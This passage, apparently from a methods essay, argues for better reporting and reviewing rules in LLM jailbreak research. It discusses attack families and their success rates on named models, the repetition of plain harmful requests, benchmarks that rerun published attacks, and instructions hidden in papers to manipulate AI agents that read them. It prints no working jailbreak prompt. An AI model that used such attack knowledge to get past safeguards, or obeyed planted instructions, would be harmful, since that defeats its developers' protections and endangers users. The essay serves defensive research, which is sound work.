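The reviewing rules give authors little reason to update their experiments during that time. Authors who resubmit need to compare their paper only with closely related work published at least three months before the original deadline. Returning reviewers should also avoid raising new issues, unless the revisions introduce a problem. A reviewer who did not ask for a newer model in the first round may therefore find it hard to ask for one in the second.

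Publication delay is a weak explanation for the age of the later victim models on Fang and colleagues' list. These models were typically about 17 months old when the papers attacking them first appeared, often as preprints. Some researchers may have waited for a conference decision before releasing a preprint, but it would take several rounds of review to account for 17 months.

In other fields, the gap between the models tested and the best available depends heavily on when testing took place. When a paper doesn't give a testing date, Gringras and Salahshoor have to assume one. If they assume the tests were run on the day of publication, the median paper's model was 14.84 points behind the best available. The gap falls to 10.45 points if they assume testing six months before publication, and to 3.83 points if they assume a year. They caution that these differences don't measure the effect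 of peer review, partly because each assumption changes which papers they can score. Authors could remove the need for these assumptions in their own papers by stating when they ran the tests.

### Publicity for security companies

Companies that sell protection for AI systems benefit when people worry about jailbreaks. HackerOne, for example, sells AI red teaming and promotes a safe harbour for it. This commercial interest may affect which results a company publishes and how it presents them, even if its findings are correct.

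This motive should favour famous, current products over old ones, since potential customers are more likely to be using them. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested an attack on six models it called state of the art and reported that the attack raised success rates by more than 60% on average. But it didn't name the models. It said it couldn't test every model and didn't want to give a false impression of particular providers.

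Leaving out the models' names avoids embarrassing potential business partners, and the attack still brings the company publicity. The motive may also be fairness, as Unit 42 says. Comparing the models attacked in company and academic papers from the same months would show whether commercial authors choose newer ones. The comparison would have to exclude articles like Unit 42's, because nobody outside the company can tell how old the six models were.

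## Reporting and reviewing rules that would help defenders

A developer who reads about a new jailbreak has to decide whether to fix the weakness now, later or not at all. They may also want to test a new defence against the attack and estimate how much work an attacker would have to do. A reporting rule helps defenders if it makes at least one of these tasks easier.

### What to fix first

Before acting on a paper, a developer needs to know which model the attack worked on, and when. Evertz and colleagues found that authors often leave the version unclear. Giving an exact version identifier solves most of this problem, but authors should also give the test date, because a company can change the filters around a model without changing the model's name.

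Authors who make claims about "LLMs" in general should test at least one current model and one guarded system, or limit their claims to the models they tested. The most effective kind of attack can differ between models, as Fang and colleagues found when they grouped their 30 attacks by how each one searches for a working prompt. On GPT-4, attacks that revise the prompt after seeing the model's answers succeeded 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 45.0% for attacks that generate many prompts and keep the best. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with averages of 26.8% for the first kind and 50.9% for the second. A developer who used the GPT-4 results to set priorities for GPT-5.1 would have focused first on the less effective of these two kinds.

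Papers should be able to limit their claims to the models they tested, because many good experiments need an open model. A team that studies why an attack works inside Llama 3.1 doesn't need to test ChatGPT, as long as the abstract names Llama 3.1. This rule is more lenient than Rando's acceptance tests, which favour targets that someone claims are robust.

Authors should also report the models on which the attack failed. Suppose it succeeds on 90%, 85%, 20%, 5% and 0% of requests to five models. If the authors publish only the two highest rates, readers see an average of 87.5%, when the average for all five is 40%. Developers also don't see that some models already resist the attack, and that evidence could help them find out why.

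Telling the developer about an attack before publication gives it time to respond. This helps less with open models, whose downloaded copies the developer can't patch. Early disclosure can also make the result impossible to reproduce, since the developer may block the attack before anyone else tries it. Authors can reduce this problem by recording the test date and keeping the model's answers.

### Whether a defence works, and what an attack costs

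A developer needs a working copy of an attack to test a defence against it properly. The attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt without the original code were weaker on average. A defence tested against weak copies would look more effective than it is.

The developer also needs to know whether the original attacks really succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy for each victim model and attack, which would keep a company from spending weeks on a weakness that appeared only because the judge made mistakes.

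To estimate an attacker's effort, defenders need to know the number of tries per request and the success rate from repeating the plain request that many times. Maple and colleagues would also have papers report results for every configuration tested. None of these figures includes the human work of designing the attack. Researchers who attack a guarded system could state how many hours they spent adapting their method to it, which would make their results easier to compare with the expert hours that AISI reports.

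### VERSIO-AI

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. They designed it for papers that test what language models can do in fields such as medicine and law, but much of it also applies to attack papers.

| | What authors state | Use in an attack paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact model version | Essential |
| 2 | Provider and means of access | Essential, since filters may differ between a website and an API |
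| 3 | Dates of testing | Essential |
| 4 | The model's tier in its family, and why they chose it | Useful when the victim is a cheap model |
| 5 | Whether the claim concerns the best models, models in everyday use or one tier | Needs adapting, to separate bare models from guarded systems |
| 6 | What they compared the model with | Needs adapting, to cover earlier attacks and repeated plain requests |
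| 7 | Whether reasoning was on | Useful |
| 8 | Reasoning effort or budget | Useful |
| 9 | Tools and retrieval | Mainly for attacks on agents |
| 10 | Agent software and multi-turn structure | For agents and attacks that use a conversation |
| 11 | Prompting strategy | Essential, including the system message |
| 12 | Sampling settings and runs per item | Essential |
| 13 | Whether the conclusion matches the evidence | Essential |

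The list has no separate item for the judge's accuracy, the choice of base prompts, the attacker's access to the weights, disclosure, or the filters around the model. Authors could complete all 13 items and still publish a success rate in which the counted successes are largely judging errors.

Gringras and Salahshoor call items 1, 5 and 7 the "Core 3" and estimate that reporting them adds about two sentences to a paper. But authors often leave such details out. Only 21% of the full texts that tested a model capable of reasoning disclosed whether reasoning was on.

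They propose that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks any of the Core 3, but their template for journals names items 1 and 3 instead, and they have not yet reconciled the two. For attack papers, the version and date are the better pair to require, because every author can supply them and an editor can check them in seconds. Whether a claim fits the model's tier is better left to reviewers, because deciding that takes judgement.

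There is no evidence yet that the checklist changes what authors do. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028.

### The 2019 robustness guide

Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers faced a similar problem earlier. Most published defences soon turned out not to work, often because the original tests were weak. In response, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for people who build or review defences.

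The guide calls for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claim of robustness may be either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits what an attacker can claim. If a paper claims that its defence withstands small changes to an image, a large change that defeats the defence may be worth publishing but does not refute that claim. Similarly, an attack that needs 1,000 queries does not refute a claim that a defence withstands attacks of up to ten queries.

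Several of the guide's other recommendations carry over to jailbreaks:

- Plot the success rate against the attacker's budget instead of reporting a single point. For a jailbreak, this could mean the rate after one, ten and 100 tries. If the rate falls as the budget grows, something is probably wrong with the experiment.
- Run a new attack on a defence that others have already broken. If it fails there, the code may be faulty.
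- Record success separately for each input, and count an input as vulnerable if any attack works on it. An average for each attack hides how much the attacks complement one another.
- Release the code. One team that examined defences from the 2018 ICLR conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them.

The advice about broken defences gives older target models such as Llama 2 a clear use, even in a paper about current products. Researchers can run a new attack on Llama 2 to check that it works at all, then test it on the current product.

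Good advice did not put an end to weak testing, as Rando and colleagues' criticism of language-model defences shows.

### Checking the code behind a paper

Security conferences have gone beyond advice and set up committees to check artifacts, the code, data and other material behind a paper. The USENIX Security Symposium introduced its committee in 2020 and CCS, another leading conference, in 2023. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) spent about eight person-years finding out how often such material works. They examined 744 papers that used machine learning, from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022.

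Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, report that only 298 of the 744 papers Olszewski and colleagues studied had artifacts, 46% of the artifacts ran, and 20% of the tested code gave the published results. The original study's figure for artifacts that ran is 44%. If the 20% refers to all 298 artifacts, Olszewski's team reproduced about 60 papers, or 8% of the total.

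Olszewski and colleagues gave up on an artifact if it still didn't run after an hour of setup and debugging, so a more patient team might have gotten more of them to run. The sample also ends before most jailbreak research began, and it covers many other uses of machine learning. The study shows that published code often fails to run, but it doesn't measure how often jailbreak code fails.

The share of papers with code did not change significantly after conferences introduced the committees. Artifacts that went through evaluation worked more often than others, but evaluation was voluntary, so authors whose code already worked may have been more willing to submit it.

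Heye and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of this checking. Their system set up 28% of the runnable artifacts without help, and in about 72% of cases the full process correctly judged whether a paper was reproducible. The system could save reviewers some work, but it is too unreliable to decide whether a conference accepts a paper.

The artifact for an attack paper should include the attacked model's saved answers and the judge's verdicts, because even perfect code is of little use once the provider retires that model.

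### What USENIX Security asks of authors

USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security Symposium, has since made sharing compulsory. Authors submitting to the 2026 conference had to provide artifacts with their papers or explain why they couldn't. USENIX would reject an accepted paper if its authors withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason. USENIX's *Submission instructions* required the committee to check that artifacts were available, but left it optional to check that they worked and reproduced the results.

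The 2026 rules also called for a threat model in papers on machine learning security. It had to cover who the attacker is, which parts of the system are exposed, and how general and practical the attack is. To describe generality honestly, authors who tested only one old model would have to admit how little they know about other models.

USENIX expected researchers to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they found them. It warned that it might reject a paper if they had not done so before submitting it, unless they made a convincing ethical case for waiting. Researchers also had to say whom they had told and what happened. For attacks that affect many companies, USENIX suggested reporting through an organization that coordinates disclosure, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

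Researchers who tested live services had to consider the costs to the provider and the effects on other users, and look for ways to scale the experiment down. A similar earlier test was not enough to justify a new one. USENIX did not forbid breaking a provider's terms of service, but it expected authors to weigh the risks first.

USENIX has loosened some of these rules for the 2027 conference. It encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, although reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The new call for papers doesn't repeat the rule about disclosure before submission, but it refers authors to the 2026 ethics guidelines. Authors must still share their artifacts or explain why they can't. If publishing the code would be dangerous, they can show it to reviewers in confidence, which suits attack papers.

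USENIX also stopped accepting papers submitted as replications. In 2026 it had invited them, including studies of why earlier results failed to replicate. A paper that reruns published jailbreaks on new models would count as a replication, and defenders need such papers more than they need another paper reporting a small gain on GPT-4o. Researchers can still submit some reruns as papers that organize and re-examine existing knowledge.

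USENIX lists jailbreaks among the attacks it considers relevant for 2027. Neither year's call requires papers to test a current model, or to report the exact model version, the test date or an estimate of the judge's errors. A paper can therefore meet the conference's fairly demanding rules about code and threat models and still leave a defender unsure which model it attacked.

### Rerunning old attacks on new models

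Even a complete report goes out of date when a new model appears. Fang and colleagues want a benchmark that adds attacks as researchers publish them and runs the whole collection on new models. Engineers can take weeks or months after publication to add an attack by hand, far longer than the team's AI agents need.

With such a benchmark, authors would supply their code and settings, and the maintainers would retest the attack on later models. Developers could see whether an old weakness had returned in each new release. Fang and colleagues also propose adding published defences, so that a grid would show which defence stops which attack.

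The system handles only text and leaves out attacks that need a model's gradients. Like other reruns of old attacks, it can't show that a model would withstand an attacker who adapts. Developers could also train their models on the public requests, and the models could then score well without being much safer. The maintainers could guard against this by keeping some of the requests private.

A collection of working attacks is also useful to criminals. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make known jailbreaks easier to run at scale, and they call for responsible release, though they have made the code public. Maintainers of a similar benchmark could publish the scores and give the attack code only to approved researchers, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the scores. Withholding the code would also give only limited protection, because AI agents can already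 rebuild some attacks well from the papers alone.

Someone could also hide instructions in a paper or its code to manipulate the AI agents that read it, so Fang and colleagues recommend treating both as untrusted.

### A rewritten abstract

Here is an invented abstract of a familiar kind:

> We present NewKey, a powerful jailbreak that achieves a 95% success rate against LLMs and outperforms all previous attacks.

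This version, in which the models and results are also invented, follows the rules:

> We tested NewKey from 2 to 13 November 2026 on 200 harmful requests, with up to 20 tries each. On Orchid 8B (March 2025 release), an open model that we ran without filters, NewKey's best configuration succeeded on 82% of requests. The strongest earlier attack succeeded on 79%, and repeating the plain requests 20 times succeeded on 41%. On Heron 4 (version 2026-10-06), a current commercial model with its provider's filters on, the rates were 7%, 5% and 2%. The earlier attack had failed on nine of the 14 requests that NewKey broke on Heron 4. NewKey never worked on Wren 2 (version 2026-09-15). These rates count only successes that a human reader confirmed. Our automated judge had given NewKey 95% on Orchid 8B and 11% on Heron 4. By the judge's count, the average across all 12 NewKey configurations on Orchid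 8B was 61%. We told Heron's developer on 16 November. Approved researchers can obtain our code and the models' answers.

The original 95% was an automated judge's score for the best of 12 configurations on one unfiltered open model. The claim to outperform all previous attacks has also been removed, because a lead of three percentage points on 200 requests could easily be due to chance.

The new abstract is less impressive but much more useful. Heron's developer learns that NewKey gets past the filters on a few requests. The earlier attack could not break most of these, so blocking that attack would not be enough. A company that uses Orchid 8B learns that someone can break two-fifths of the requests just by repeating them. If space is short, the authors could move the judge's figures and the average for all configurations into the results table.

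### Objections

Some research groups can't afford to test commercial flagships. The table gives rough costs for 100 requests, assuming 500-token answers and prices of $0.20 per million output tokens for a small open model and $25 for a flagship.

| Rule | Approximate extra cost |
|---|---|
| Exact version, test date and number of tries | Two or three sentences |
| Claim limited to the models tested | None |
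| Failures, and results for every configuration already run | A table in an appendix |
| Disclosure to the developer | A few emails, and perhaps a delay |
| Plain requests repeated 50 times, small open model | $0.50 |
| Plain requests repeated 50 times, flagship | $63, or $313 with 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per answer |
| Human check of 100 answers for one victim and attack | Just over three hours, at two minutes each |
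| One run of PAIR on a flagship | Up to $75, or $375 with hidden reasoning |
| Code that strangers can run | Often days of work |

The rules in the first three rows cost almost nothing, and conferences could reasonably apply them to every attack paper. Many groups can afford a test on a flagship model, but repeating it for several attacks and models becomes expensive. Poorer groups can avoid that cost by limiting their claims. Gringras and Salahshoor also want research grants to cover evaluation, including access to commercial models.

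Stricter rules also give reviewers more reasons to reject papers, and a reviewer who dislikes a paper can always ask for one more model. A requirement to test guarded systems would give the companies that control access to them some influence over who can publish. Conferences can reduce both problems by telling reviewers to accept a narrower claim in place of a new experiment. ACL Rolling Review's rule about closed models already works similarly.

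The rules could also lead more researchers to attack live services. Authors can reduce the burden on those services by developing an attack on an open model and using the commercial product only for a small final test, but small tests are less precise. If an attack fails on all 30 requests, the true success rate could still be as high as 10% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 requests, the limit falls to about 3%. A researcher might lose an account over even a small test, which is a good reason for companies to offer a safe harbour before conferences make such tests compulsory.

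Finally, authors may fill in a checklist without thinking. Carlini and colleagues put a warning against this first in their list of the most serious flaws. They point out that a useless defence could satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences of the time did not. Editors can discourage empty answers by asking for facts that a reader can check instead of ticks. For example, a form can ask for the model version rather than whether the paper reports it.

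Authors can comply honestly with a rule requiring them to test a current model, yet defeat its purpose by choosing whichever one is easiest to break. Timm and colleagues found Grok 4.5 far easier to break than Claude Fable 5, although both models were current. Reviewers should ask why the authors chose the model they attacked and whether they tried any others.
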